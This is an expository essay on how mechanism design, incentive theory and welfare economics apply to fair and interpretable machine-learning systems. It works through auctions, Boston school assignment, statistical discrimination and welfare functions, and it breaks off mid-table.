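# Mechanism Design and Incentive Theory for Fair and Understandable Machine-Learning Systems

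## The ideas from economics that the work needs

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to set rules for people who have their own interests and know things the rule-setter does not. Auctions, school-assignment procedures and tax schedules are familiar examples. The field draws on incentive theory, the study of how rewards and penalties shape what people do, and on welfare economics, the study of how to rank outcomes by how well off everyone is.

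These subjects matter to machine learning because banks, schools, employers and public agencies now use learned rules to decide who gets what. A bank that scores loan applicants is in much the same position as an auctioneer, because the applicants want a particular result, know more about themselves than the bank does, and can often change what the bank sees. *Bridging Machine Learning and Mechanism Design towards Algorithmic Fairness* (Finocchiaro, Maio and colleagues, 2021) finds that machine learning has traditionally treated people as data points without agency, and that mechanism design tends to miss systematic discrimination between groups.

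Economists call the party that sets the rule the principal, or decision-maker. The people to whom the rule applies are the agents.

### What a supervised learning system does

Most scoring systems of this kind use supervised learning. The developer starts with past cases, each with features, which are recorded facts about a person (income, debts, years in the job), and a label, which is the outcome to predict (whether the person repaid). A training algorithm then fits a rule that predicts the label from the features.

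To judge the rule, the developer chooses a loss function, which puts a number on each error, and takes the average. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, write this average as

Risk(θ, D) = average of ℓ(θ; z) over cases z from the distribution D

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the rule, z for one person's features and label, ℓ for the loss, and D for the pattern of features and labels in the population. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the risk is the share of wrong predictions. Training is a search for the θ with the lowest average loss on past cases, in the hope that new cases will follow the same pattern.

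That hope depends on D staying put once the rule is in force. For a weather forecast this is safe, since rain does not respond to predictions. With people it can fail in at least two ways:

- People change their features. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, take the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents could buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.
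- The decision changes the outcome. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the case of a lender who charges higher interest to people with a high predicted risk of default, and so makes their default more likely.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore write D(θ) instead of D to show that the data depend on which rule the decision-maker deploys. Ordinary supervised learning is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), widely used supervised models still assume a fixed distribution, and developers mainly respond to shifts by retraining.

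### Utility, private information and mechanisms

Predicting how people will respond to a rule requires a description of what they want. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a given person. Economists usually assume that people act to maximize their own utility, or their average utility when the outcome is uncertain. In the lecture notes *Networks and Markets*, Garg defines a winning bidder's utility in an auction as the value of the item to that bidder minus the payment. A bidder who neither wins nor pays has a utility of zero.

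Private information is whatever an agent knows and the decision-maker does not. Economists call it the agent's type. A bidder's type is the value they place on the item. In *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021), a loan applicant's type is their true financial situation. Bidders with different types want different things, whereas practically every loan applicant wants a loan on good terms, and the type matters because the bank's preferred decision depends on it. More data will not necessarily reveal an agent's type. *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (Jordan, 2025) distinguishes this uncertainty from statistical uncertainty, arguing that people have reasons to withhold what they know, so the remedy is a mechanism rather than a larger sample.

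A mechanism is a rule that turns what people report or do into an outcome for them. The definition goes back to Leonid Hurwicz, whose 1960 work began the field. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) describes Hurwicz's version as a system in which participants send messages and a rule, fixed beforehand, assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. A message can be a bid, a ranked list of schools or a completed application form. In a direct mechanism, each participant's message is a report of their type, which may be false.

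A mechanism puts the agents in a game, because each agent's outcome may depend on what the others do. An equilibrium is a stable way of playing that game. In a Nash equilibrium, each agent's choice is the best one given the others' choices. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, agents do not know one another's types, and each makes the choice that is best on average given their beliefs about those types. A dominant strategy is a choice that is best whatever anyone else does. Game theorists usually start with a game and predict its outcome, but mechanism designers, as Jordan puts it, work in the inverse direction, from a desired outcome to a game that has it as an equilibrium.

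A mechanism is incentive compatible if telling the truth is each agent's best strategy, given what the agent expects the others to do. It is strategyproof if telling the truth is a dominant strategy. Hurwicz's original 1972 notion of incentive compatibility was the stronger of the two, and some authors still use the term that way.

### A second-price auction, worked through

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe want the same painting. It is worth 10 to Ana, 7 to Ben and 4 to Chloe, and nobody knows the others' values. Each hands in a sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If all three bid their true values, Ana wins, pays 7 and has a utility of 10 − 7 = 3, while Ben and Chloe each have a utility of zero.

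None of the three could do better by bidding something else. Ana wins and pays 7 with any bid above 7, so bidding 8 or 20 would be no better than bidding 10. If she bid below 7, she would lose the painting and her gain of 3. Ben can win only by bidding more than 10, and he would then pay 10 for something worth 7 to him, a loss of 3. Chloe would lose 6 in the same way.

The same argument works for any numbers. A winning bidder with value v pays B, the highest bid among the others, and so gains v − B. The bidder's own bid affects only who wins, not the price the winner pays. The bidder therefore does best to win when v is above B and lose when v is below B, and bidding exactly v does both. This is true for any B, so bidding truthfully is best whatever the others do, which makes the auction strategyproof. Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* set out this reasoning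 in 1961, assuming that bidders do not collude. The seller must also charge the actual second-highest bid.

In a first-price auction the winner pays his or her own bid, so the advice to bid truthfully no longer holds. If Ana bids her full value of 10, she wins but gains nothing. She should bid less, but the lower she bids, the more she risks losing, and her best bid depends on what she thinks Ben and Chloe will do. Vickrey solved a simple case, in which every value between zero and some maximum is equally likely and all the bidders know this. In equilibrium, each of N bidders then bids (N − 1)/N of his or her value. With three bidders that is two thirds, so the bids are about 6.67, 4.67 and 2.67. Ana still wins and pays 6.67.

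The seller gets 7 under one format and 6.67 under the other, but only because of these particular values. Over many such auctions the average price is the same, because when the highest of three values is 10, the second-highest averages two thirds of 10. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), this revenue equivalence assumes that bidders' values are independent and come from the same distribution, and that bidders care only about average gains. When bidders differ in known ways, either format can bring in more. In either case, the second-price format saves bidders effort. Vickrey pointed out that they need only work out what the item is worth to them, without studying the competition.

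The painting auction also meets a participation constraint, which requires that no agent be worse off taking part than staying away. An entry fee of 4 would violate it, since even Ana, who gains 3 without the fee, would do better by staying away. In many settings, the constraint conflicts with other goals. Hurwicz proved in 1972 that in a standard exchange economy no strategyproof mechanism can satisfy it and also guarantee a Pareto-optimal result, meaning one in which nobody could gain without someone else losing. The auction can meet all three requirements because only the buyers have private information and the seller keeps whatever they pay.

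### The revelation principle and the price of a lie

By the revelation principle, if a mechanism produces an outcome in equilibrium, some incentive-compatible direct mechanism produces it too. A designer looking for the best mechanism can therefore search only the incentive-compatible direct ones, rather than every possible combination of messages and rules.

The first-price auction shows why. A clerk could ask each bidder for his or her value and bid two thirds of it on the bidder's behalf. If Ana reports her true value of 10, the clerk bids 6.67, which is what she would have bid herself. If she reports 9, the clerk bids 6, which she could have bid before but chose not to. Reporting the truth is therefore best for her as long as the others are truthful too, and the painting goes to the same person at the same price as without the clerk.

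The first of two qualifications is that the new mechanism may have other equilibria, including bad ones. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that the principle holds in every environment only if the designer assumes that agents will play the equilibrium she likes best. If she can use payments freely, and everyone's utility simply adds or subtracts the money, she can adjust the payments so that truth-telling is the only equilibrium and lose almost nothing. School boards and aid agencies can rarely use payments this way.

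The other qualification, which matters more for machine learning, is that the usual form of the principle assumes people can make any report without effort or penalty, so that any type can pass for any other. A bidder can write down any number, but a person with heavy debts and no job cannot easily pass for someone wealthy and secure. Zhang and colleagues note that decision-makers in classification depend on this difficulty: if all applicants want the same outcome and can lie without effort or penalty, they all send whichever report gets the best treatment, and the decision-maker learns nothing.

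When lying is costly, the best rule may not be one that people answer truthfully. *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart, 2017) gives a small example. A buyer inspects a crate of produce that is fresh, decent or rotten, and wants to accept it unless it is rotten. The seller gains 20 from a sale and can use dyes and scents to make the produce look better. Making decent produce look fresh costs 10, making rotten produce look decent costs 10, and making rotten produce look fresh costs 30.

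| Buyer's rule | Seller of fresh produce | Seller of decent produce | Seller of rotten produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept crates that look fresh or decent | Sells, gains 20 | Sells, gains 20 | Spends 10 on dye, sells, gains 10 |
| Accept only crates that look fresh | Sells, gains 20 | Spends 10 on dye, sells, gains 10 | Does not sell, since dye would cost 30 |

The stricter rule gives the buyer exactly what she wanted, but only because the seller of decent produce spends 10 on dye to disguise it. No truthful mechanism can match this result. For decent produce to sell without disguise, the buyer must accept crates that look decent, and she will then accept rotten ones too.

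### Moving first

The buyer's rule also depends on the order of play. She announces it, and the seller sees it before deciding what to do. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader solves it backwards by working out the follower's best response to each rule she might announce, then choosing the rule with the best result, as in the table.

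Her advantage also depends on commitment, which means she must be able to keep to her choice. If an undyed crate of decent produce arrived, she would be sorry to turn it away. But if sellers expected her to give in, those with rotten produce would spend 10 to make it look decent.

A lender that publishes a scoring rule is a leader in the same sense. Researchers usually model it that way in strategic classification, the study of classifiers whose subjects spend money or effort to change their features and win a favourable decision. But *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) shows that which side leads depends on how fast each adjusts, and that a decision-maker who only reacts to people's changes can end up as the follower.

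### What "fair" and "interpretable" mean in machine learning

Definitions of fairness in machine learning are numerous, and Finocchiaro and colleagues sort most of them into group and individual fairness.

Group fairness compares rates across groups, often groups that the law protects. A parity constraint requires some rate to be equal across groups, such as the share of applicants a lender accepts or the share of creditworthy applicants it wrongly refuses. Equalizing one rate can leave another unequal. Suppose two groups each send 100 applicants, and 60 in the first group and 30 in the second would repay. A lender with perfect foresight accepts exactly those applicants, so its error rates are zero in both groups, but its acceptance rates are 60% and 30%. To accept 45 from each group, it would have to refuse 15 people in the first who would repay and lend to 15 in the second who would not.

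Individual fairness requires treating similar people similarly. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined it formally in 2012, using a measure of how alike any two people are for the purpose at hand. This measure is hard to choose because two applicants with the same savings look alike on paper, though one may have had to work much harder to save the money.

In both cases, fairness usually enters as a constraint, and the developer minimises average error among the rules that satisfy it. Mechanism designers more often build their concern for people into the goal through a social welfare function, which combines everyone's utility into one score. Most parity constraints contain no utilities, so they treat a positive decision as worth the same to everyone who receives it.

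An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can follow. The simplest example is a points table. A bank might give an applicant two points for a steady job and one for a year without missed payments, and approve a loan at three points. An applicant who has the table can redo the sum and get the same answer as the bank.

The alternative is to keep a complicated model and add an explanation afterwards. Alape Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus write in *Explainability in Mechanism Design* that, in AI research, an explanation is an accurate proxy for the model that people can understand, while a justification argues that a decision is good and need not describe how the system reached it. Because a proxy is separate from the model, the two can give different results for a particular applicant. This can't happen with the points table, because the table is itself the model.

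An explanation gives an applicant information about the decision in his or her own case. Transparency is disclosure of the decision rule itself. A bank can tell a refused applicant that her debts were too high without publishing its rule. It can also use a points table and keep it secret, so that only its staff can follow how each decision was made.

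## Why economics met these problems first, and when its tools fit

Economists took up the problems of trust and fairness between self-interested people because they study how people behave when resources are scarce. People then have reason to hide what they know, and they behave differently when the rules change. By the mid-1970s economists had worked through both difficulties in markets, taxation and monetary policy.

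### Hidden information in markets and taxes

George Akerlof's 1970 article on used cars showed how a market can fail when buyers cannot check what sellers tell them. Suppose owners value their cars at anything from $0 to $2,000, with every value equally likely, and buyers would value each car at one and a half times as much, so every car ought to be sold. But only the owner knows how good a car is, so all the cars must sell at the same price. At $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that are willing to sell. Their cars are worth $500 to them on average, and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. At $750 the better of these cars drop out too, the average falls again, and this continues until nothing sells. Honest owners of good cars also lose, since they cannot prove that their cars are good. Akerlof pointed to guarantees, brand names and licences as ways of repairing such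 markets.

James Mirrlees studied a similar problem in taxation in 1971. A government may want to tax people according to what they can earn, but it sees only what they do earn. Suppose a surgeon can earn $800 in a day and a porter $200. If the tax on $800 is too heavy, the surgeon will work a quarter of the day, earn $200 and pay the porter's tax, leaving the government less to give the porter. The best schedule must therefore leave the surgeon at least as well off earning $800 as earning $200. This is an incentive-compatibility condition, although nobody files a false report. Mirrlees had expected the analysis to support high tax rates and found that it did not. Economists who made different assumptions about incomes and how people respond to tax have since arrived at much higher rates.

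### Measures that fail once someone relies on them

Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar wording, that when a measure becomes a target, it is no longer a good measure. For example, the number of books in a home reveals little about a child once parents fill the attic with unread books to win a school place.

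Robert Lucas gave a more general argument in 1976. At the time, economists forecast the effects of policy with large models fitted to past data. But the data came from people living under the old policy, who might act differently under a new one. In many past years, for example, unemployment had been low when inflation was high. If a government raises inflation on purpose to create jobs, workers and firms come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, and the extra jobs disappear. Lucas concluded that a model for choosing policy must describe what people want and expect. The same difficulty arises in machine learning, where D(θ) denotes data that depend on the rule in force.

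### How Boston assigned school places

In the painting auction, the price determined who got the painting. A city cannot sell places at its public schools, so it needs another rule for assigning them, and families will respond to whatever rule it picks. Boston is the best-documented case of how such a rule can go wrong.

From 1999 to 2005 the city used a rule now known as the Boston mechanism. Each family ranked up to five schools. Each school had a priority order over children, which favoured those already entitled to a place, then those with a brother or sister at the school and, for half of the seats, those who lived within walking distance. A lottery broke ties. The rule then worked in rounds:

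- In round 1, each school looked only at the children who had ranked it first and gave them seats in priority order. These places were final.
- In round 2, schools with seats left looked at the remaining children who had ranked them second, and so on down the lists.

A child who ranked a popular school second therefore had no chance there if it filled up in round 1, however high her priority.

The city replaced this rule with deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley had described in 1962. Each student applies to her first choice. Each school holds its highest-priority applicants, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice. Each school then compares its new applicants with those it is holding, and may reject students it held earlier. Places become final only when there are no more rejections.

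### Both rules on three students

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) shows the difference with an example. Here the students are Dana, Eli and Farah, and the schools are Ash, Birch and Cedar, each with one seat.

| Student | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Birch | Ash | Cedar |
| Eli | Birch | Cedar | Ash |
| Farah | Ash | Birch | Cedar |

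Ash's priority order is Eli, Dana, Farah. Birch's is Farah, Eli, Dana. Cedar's order makes no difference to the results.

Suppose first that all three families rank the schools honestly under the Boston mechanism. Eli gets Birch ahead of Dana, Farah gets Ash because she is the only child who ranked it first, and Dana is left with Cedar. Dana has higher priority than Farah at Ash, but she ranked it second, and the place was already taken when her second choice was considered.

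If Dana's parents understand the rule, they will put Ash first. Dana then gets Ash, Eli still gets Birch, and Farah ends up at Cedar, her last choice. Farah had the highest priority at Birch but didn't get in because her family truthfully ranked it second.

Under deferred acceptance with honest lists, Dana and Eli apply to Birch, and Farah applies to Ash. Birch keeps Eli and rejects Dana, who then applies to Ash. Dana has higher priority than Farah at Ash, so Ash drops Farah, who applies to Birch. Birch keeps Farah and drops Eli, who goes to Cedar.

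| Rule | Dana | Eli | Farah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, all honest | Cedar (third choice) | Birch (first) | Ash (first) |
| Boston, Dana strategic | Ash (second) | Birch (first) | Cedar (third) |
| Deferred acceptance, all honest | Ash (second) | Cedar (second) | Birch (second) |

A student has justified envy if she prefers a school to her own and that school has an empty seat or has admitted someone with lower priority. Dana has justified envy towards Farah in the first row, Farah has it towards Eli in the second, and nobody has it in the third. Deferred acceptance never leaves justified envy, because a school rejects a student only when students with higher priority fill all its seats. It is also strategyproof for students, because a student rejected by her first choice can still compete for her second with her full priority.

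The result is not Pareto-optimal, because Dana and Farah would both be happier if they swapped schools. But the swap would put Dana at Birch, where Eli has priority over her, so Eli would have justified envy. Another strategyproof rule, top trading cycles, lets students trade their priorities. Farah has first claim on Birch and Eli on Ash, so they exchange claims and both get their first choice. This assignment is Pareto-optimal, but it leaves Dana at Cedar with justified envy towards Farah.

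### Why the city changed in 2005

In 2001–02, between 77% and 86% of students in the three main entry grades got the school they had listed first. These figures may overstate how well the old system worked, because the school a family listed first might not have been the one it most wanted. The city's own school guide advised parents to consider less popular schools for a better chance of their "first choice", and a parents' group in the west of the city told its members to pick a popular school first only if they put a safe one second.

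Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, looked for families who had and had not followed such advice. They could not see anyone's true preferences, so they focused on a mistake visible in the lists, ranking a school second when more children rank it first than it has seats. Many parents evidently knew about this mistake. The Lyndon school had 50 seats, and 151 families ranked it first but only 45 ranked it second. But the Timilty, a citywide middle school, had 263 seats and 618 families who ranked it first, and 536 still ranked it second, with no chance of getting in.

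Of 15,135 students, 19% listed two such schools at the top, and 27% of those got none of their choices. Among all students, between 5% and 8% got none, depending on the grade. The gap overstates the harm from the mistake, because children who want popular schools are more likely to miss out under any rule. When Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues deleted only the wasted second choice and ran the assignment again, 63 of the 782 unassigned students got a school on their list. This small number is a lower bound, because it leaves out every mistake that depends on what a family really wanted.

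Superintendent Thomas Payzant recommended the change in May 2005, mainly so that families could list their true choices without risk. He added that a strategyproof rule "levels the playing field" for parents who do not strategize or do so badly. Staff could also give every family the same simple advice, and the lists would show which schools parents actually wanted. A community task force had earlier preferred top trading cycles, but Payzant argued that some priorities, such as having a sibling at a school, belong to a particular child and should not be traded. The School Committee voted for deferred acceptance in July.

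On the old elementary-school lists, deferred acceptance would have given 73.7% of children their stated first choice, against 77.9% under the Boston mechanism. The designers expected its advantage to come from safer and more honest lists, not from a higher first-choice rate. But some people misreport even when a rule is strategyproof.

### Who benefited from the old rule

At a public hearing, the leader of the parents' group opposed the change and asked for more help in making informed choices. Pathak and Sönmez offer an explanation using a model in which sincere families always report their true preferences, while sophisticated families choose the best list given what everyone else does. They prove that the equilibria of the Boston mechanism are exactly the assignments without justified envy when priorities are modified to place sincere students below sophisticated ones at every school the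 sincere students do not rank first. Sophisticated families do at least as well in their preferred equilibrium as under deferred acceptance. They also have no reason to teach others to strategize, since another family becoming sophisticated can hurt them but cannot help them.

Other equilibria could be worse for sophisticated families, but in simulations with Boston's data the choice of equilibrium changed the assigned school of fewer than one student on average. More seriously, sincere families can also gain from the Boston mechanism, at the expense of other sincere families who rank the same school lower. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) studies large cities where many children share the same priority, as they did in Boston, and finds that many sincere and many sophisticated students can prefer either rule. One reason is that the Boston mechanism lets a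 family that strongly wants one school gamble its first choice on it, whereas a lottery under deferred acceptance treats keen and lukewarm applicants alike. The fairness argument for the 2005 reform is therefore strong where priorities are detailed and weaker where a lottery decides most places. The argument that families should not have to study each school's popularity holds in both cases.

### The case for using these ideas in learning systems

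Jordan argues that learning systems need the same kind of design because they now operate among people with interests of their own. Machine learning combines computation with statistical inference, econometrics combines inference with economics, and algorithmic game theory combines economics with computation, but no established field combines all three. Jordan's example is a platform that sells a service, such as access to credit, learns from its customers' data and then sells the data to other companies. Customers lose privacy and get nothing in return, so they may leave. The platform could promise to add random noise to the data before selling it. More noise would attract customers, who bring more data, but buyers would pay less for noisier data. How much noise to add depends on how customers and buyers respond, so Jordan would model the three parties' interaction as a game and look for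 its equilibrium.

Jordan, who sits on the board of United Masters, cites the company as an example of a working design. It uses learned recommendations to match musicians with brands and pays musicians when brands use their songs. It has signed more than 1.5 million musicians, which shows that musicians are willing to join but not how much they earn.

In online advertising, for example, a platform predicts how likely each user is to click on each advert, then auctions the space. Suppose an employer bids 5 cents to show a job advert to any user, man or woman. If the highest rival bid is 4 cents for a man and 6 cents for a woman, because fashion companies are competing for women, only men will see the job advert. This can happen even when the predictions are equally accurate for both sexes and the auction sells each space to the highest bidder. Finocchiaro and colleagues use this problem to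 argue that someone who examines only the predictions, or only the auction, can miss unfairness in the whole system.

In their example of American health insurance, incentives get in the way of an ordinary statistical remedy. Regulators move money from insurers with cheaper customers to insurers with more expensive ones, so that no insurer gains by avoiding the sick. A model predicts each customer's costs from age, sex and diagnoses, but it is systematically wrong for some groups, and insurers can design their plans to deter people whose costs it underestimates. A statistician would normally add more data, but the insurers supply the data and could record extra diagnoses to collect more money.

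### What mechanism design leaves out

Mechanism designers also have weaknesses. They usually assume that people know their preferences and can communicate them, and that the data come from a fixed, known distribution. In an advertising auction, for example, the designer takes the click predictions as given, even if past discrimination by advertisers shaped the data behind them. Finocchiaro and colleagues also point out that designers tend to judge fairness person by person, which can hide a pattern across groups.

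School choice has the same weakness. Deferred acceptance respects the priorities, but the priorities may be unfair. In a segregated city, priority for children who live nearby can carry segregation into the schools without giving anyone justified envy. Using Boston as a case study, Hitzig (2019) argues in *The normative gap* that economists' objectives can drift from policymakers' goals, and that the technical form of the design then makes it harder for the public to object. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues had seen it as an advantage that a transparent mechanism moves some questions out of politics and leaves clearer ones behind. Either view can be right, depending on whether the city debates the priorities and the supply of good schools as openly as the algorithm. Boston later adopted a home-based plan, in which a family's address determines which schools it can list. According to the Boston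 Teachers Union, a study that the school district commissioned found that this plan had increased inequality.

Labour economists have studied discrimination since the 1950s. In Gary Becker's 1957 theory, discrimination comes from employers' tastes. A prejudiced employer acts as if hiring from one group carried an extra cost, even with perfect information about every applicant. Becker reasoned that such employers give up profit, so competition should weaken them. Critics find the theory too simple, and the evidence for it varies by setting.

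Edmund Phelps (1972) and Kenneth Arrow (1973) showed that unequal treatment does not require prejudice. An employer who sees only a noisy test score will sensibly combine it with what is known about the applicant's group:

Estimated ability = r × own score + (1 − r) × group average

Here r is the reliability of the test, from 0 to 1. With r = 0.6, two applicants who both score 80 get estimates of 76 and 72 if their groups average 70 and 60. Economists call this statistical discrimination. A learning algorithm trained only to minimise error will do the same if its features include group membership or a proxy for it.

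Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury (1993) explained how the difference between groups might arise. Suppose two groups have equal ability, but employers believe that few people in one group have trained for skilled work, so they hold that group to a higher standard. Training then does less to improve its members' chances of skilled work, so fewer of them train, and the employers turn out to be right. More data would confirm the belief. A hiring quota may not help either. It can persuade employers that they were wrong, but if they meet the quota by lowering the standard for the group, its members have even less reason to train. Aislinn Bohren and colleagues (2019) consider employers whose beliefs about a group are mistaken, and there better data could help.

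Specialists in educational testing and the law have worked on these problems for just as long. In 1968 the psychologist Anne Cleary called a test biased if it systematically predicted too high or too low a result for members of some group. Robert Thorndike proposed a different standard in 1971, under which each group's share of the places should match its share of the people who would succeed. In the same year the US Supreme Court ruled in *Griggs v. Duke Power* that an employer could not use tests that disproportionately excluded Black applicants unless the tests were related to the job. In 1978 federal guidelines added the rule of thumb that a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it falls below four fifths of the highest group's rate. Parity constraints in machine learning are closely related to these standards.

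### Four questions to ask first

Mechanism design takes effort, and some learning systems do not need it. Four questions help to decide:

- **Do people control the inputs?** If so, the data may change once the rule is in force.
- **Do they want something other than what the designer wants?** If so, they may use that control to mislead.
- **Is something scarce?** If so, a prediction for each person is not enough, and the designer also needs a rule for deciding between people.
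- **Can they leave?** If so, the system must offer them enough to stay, and those who go may differ from those who remain.

The first two matter most together. A patient controls what she tells her doctor, but she normally has no reason to lie, because they both want the right diagnosis.

| Question | Tumour detector | Loan score | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control the inputs? | No, a patient cannot edit a scan | Partly, through debts, accounts and stated income | Yes, through clicks, ratings, titles and tags |
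| Want something different? | No, both want a correct reading | Yes, even applicants unlikely to repay may want the loan | Often, since creators want views and the platform wants revenue |
| Something scarce? | Not the reading itself | Yes, the money to lend | Yes, the top places on the screen |
| Free to leave? | Seldom in practice | Yes, if other lenders will have them | Yes, both users and creators |

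For the tumour detector, ordinary supervised learning is the right starting point. Its developers must still check whether it misses more tumours in some groups of patients, but that is a question about errors, not incentives. Mechanism design becomes relevant if a hospital uses the score to decide who gets scarce operating time first, or if the hospital is paid more for each tumour it reports.

The loan score raises all four issues. Applicants can pay down a card just before applying or overstate their income, and the lender must divide limited funds among them. Applicants can also leave, which brings back Akerlof's problem. If a lender cannot tell safe borrowers from risky ones and raises its interest rate for everyone, the safe ones are the first to find a better offer elsewhere, and the remaining borrowers are riskier on average.

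Whether a recommender needs incentive design depends on what it recommends. Jordan sees little need for it when a shop suggests physical goods, since the suggestion only makes an existing market work better. On a music or video service, the ranking largely determines who gets an audience, and so who gets paid. Creators therefore have reason to manipulate the ranking, and Finocchiaro and colleagues note that this can distort who gets seen even when the platform keeps its model secret.

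## Choosing what the system should maximise

After finding an incentive problem, a designer must decide what result the rules should produce. Most developers of machine-learning systems try to maximise accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, but accuracy doesn't measure how much each person gains or loses from a decision. Welfare economists combine those gains and losses in a social welfare function.

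### Three ways to combine utilities

Suppose a city must choose between three ways of distributing a grant, and the choice affects two groups of the same size. If u₁ and u₂ are the groups' average utilities, the city could score each policy in any of these ways:

Weighted sum = w₁ × u₁ + w₂ × u₂

Nash product = u₁ × u₂

Worst-off rule = the smaller of u₁ and u₂

In the weighted sum, w₁ and w₂ are the welfare weights, which determine how much a gain to each group counts. Jeremy Bentham and later utilitarians gave everyone the same weight. The mathematician John Nash proposed the product in 1950 as a solution to bargaining between two people. The worst-off rule comes from the work of the philosopher John Rawls. With equal weights of 1, the scores are:

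| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Product | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | **12** | 20 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 11 | **28** | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | **5** |

Each formula ranks a different policy highest. Moving from A to B takes 3 from the first group and gives the second only 2, so the sum falls. The product rises because it depends on proportional changes, and the first group loses 30% while the second doubles its utility. Moving from B to C takes 2 from the first group and gives the second only 1, but the loss does not count under the worst-off rule because the first group is still no worse off than the second.

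The weighted sum can also favour B or C if the second group's weight is large enough. Policy A scores highest when w₂ is less than 1.5 times w₁, B when it is between 1.5 and 2 times w₁, and C when it is more than twice w₁. A city that uses a weighted sum and chooses C therefore values a gain to the second group at least twice as much as the same gain to the first.

Some economists, including Lionel Robbins in the 1930s, have objected that nobody can measure one person's utility on the same scale as another's. This objection affects the three formulas differently. Suppose the city measures the second group's utility in units a third of the size, so that its numbers become 6, 12 and 15. Each group's actual benefit is unchanged, but C now has the highest sum and B is now best under the worst-off rule. B still has the highest product, because tripling one group's numbers triples every product.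 However, the product needs a meaningful zero, such as what each group would have without the grant. Adding 10 to all the second group's original numbers would give A the highest product.

Designers can often compare something more concrete than utility, such as income, years of schooling or days of illness, and then check whether measuring it on a different scale would change their choice. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) argues that a government can justifiably compare people's utilities when it has a strong interest in how a resource is distributed. A private firm has a weaker claim to do so on society's behalf.

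### Accuracy as a social welfare function

Developers who maximise accuracy may think that they have avoided these choices. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy*, show that they have not. They write welfare as

Welfare = average of w(x) × u(x, y) over the population

where x stands for a person's features, y for the outcome to predict, w for the person's weight and u for the person's utility under the policy. Now give everyone a weight of 1, and let utility be 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong. The formula then gives the share of right predictions, which is accuracy. Maximising accuracy therefore amounts to assuming that a right prediction is worth the same to everyone and that everyone counts equally.

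Rosenfeld and Xu take the example of a school with money to help some students pass an exam they need to graduate. The school selects students by using data on past participants to predict who will benefit. This method doesn't account for the fact that some students need the qualification more than others, some will turn down the help, and some may try to look more suitable than they are. Even if the school maximises the number of passes, it has not considered how the benefits are spread.

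To deal with these problems, Rosenfeld and Xu extend the usual objective in three steps, which they call orders.

**Order 0** keeps accuracy as the source of utility but weights each correct prediction by how much it is worth to the person. No model is right about everyone, so accuracy is a scarce resource. Suppose the school has two groups of 50 students. One model is right about 48 students in the first group and 40 in the second, and another is right about 43 in each. The first model is more accurate, with 88 correct predictions against 86. But if a correct prediction is worth 1 to students in the first group and 2 to those in the second, who cannot afford private tutors, the second model scores higher, with 43 + 86 = 129 against 48 + 80 = 128.

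**Order 1** adds the decisions that the school bases on its predictions, and the limits on them. If there are only 30 places, the objective becomes

Average of r(a, y), with no more than 30 students admitted

where a is the decision about a student and r is its value to the school. A student must now do better than the other applicants instead of passing a fixed mark, so one student's extra preparation can cost another a place. If the school wants what is best for its students, r can measure their welfare. Commercial operators often want something else.

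**Order 2** adds people's own choices, so the value depends on the decision, the student's response and the outcome. The school might offer all 30 places to the students who would benefit most, but 18 of them might refuse because the classes clash with their jobs. A school that anticipated this could change the timetable or make more offers.

*Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare* proposes a research programme but does not test it. Rosenfeld and Xu consider the objection that developers could build accurate models and leave the economics to their users. That can work when the predictions are good for everyone and people do not respond to the policy. But a model with limited accuracy already favours some people through its errors, as in the two groups of 50, and its users may be unable to undo this.

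A more serious gap is that Rosenfeld and Xu mostly set aside how the decision affects the outcome, even though the school offers help in order to improve that outcome. Suppose help would raise one student's chance of passing from 90% to 95% and another's from 30% to 60%. A model that predicts only who will pass after getting help ranks the first student higher, though help raises the second student's chance by six times as much. The school can't estimate these gains from data on past participants alone, because it also needs to know how similar students do without help.

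### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

A designer who accepts that some welfare function is unavoidable still has to pick one. Rawls suggested choosing between societies from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which person you would be. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) applies this test to predictive models. The developer imagines being one of the people the model will make predictions about, without knowing which one, and asks which model a cautious person would prefer.

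The table compares four models that give different benefits, such as predicted salaries, to five people. The last column gives one possible score for each model, the average of the square roots of the benefits.

| Model | Benefits to the five people | Total | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 each | 4 | 0.894 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 4 | 0.884 |
| 3 | 1 each | 5 | 1.000 |
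| 4 | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 5 | 0.996 |

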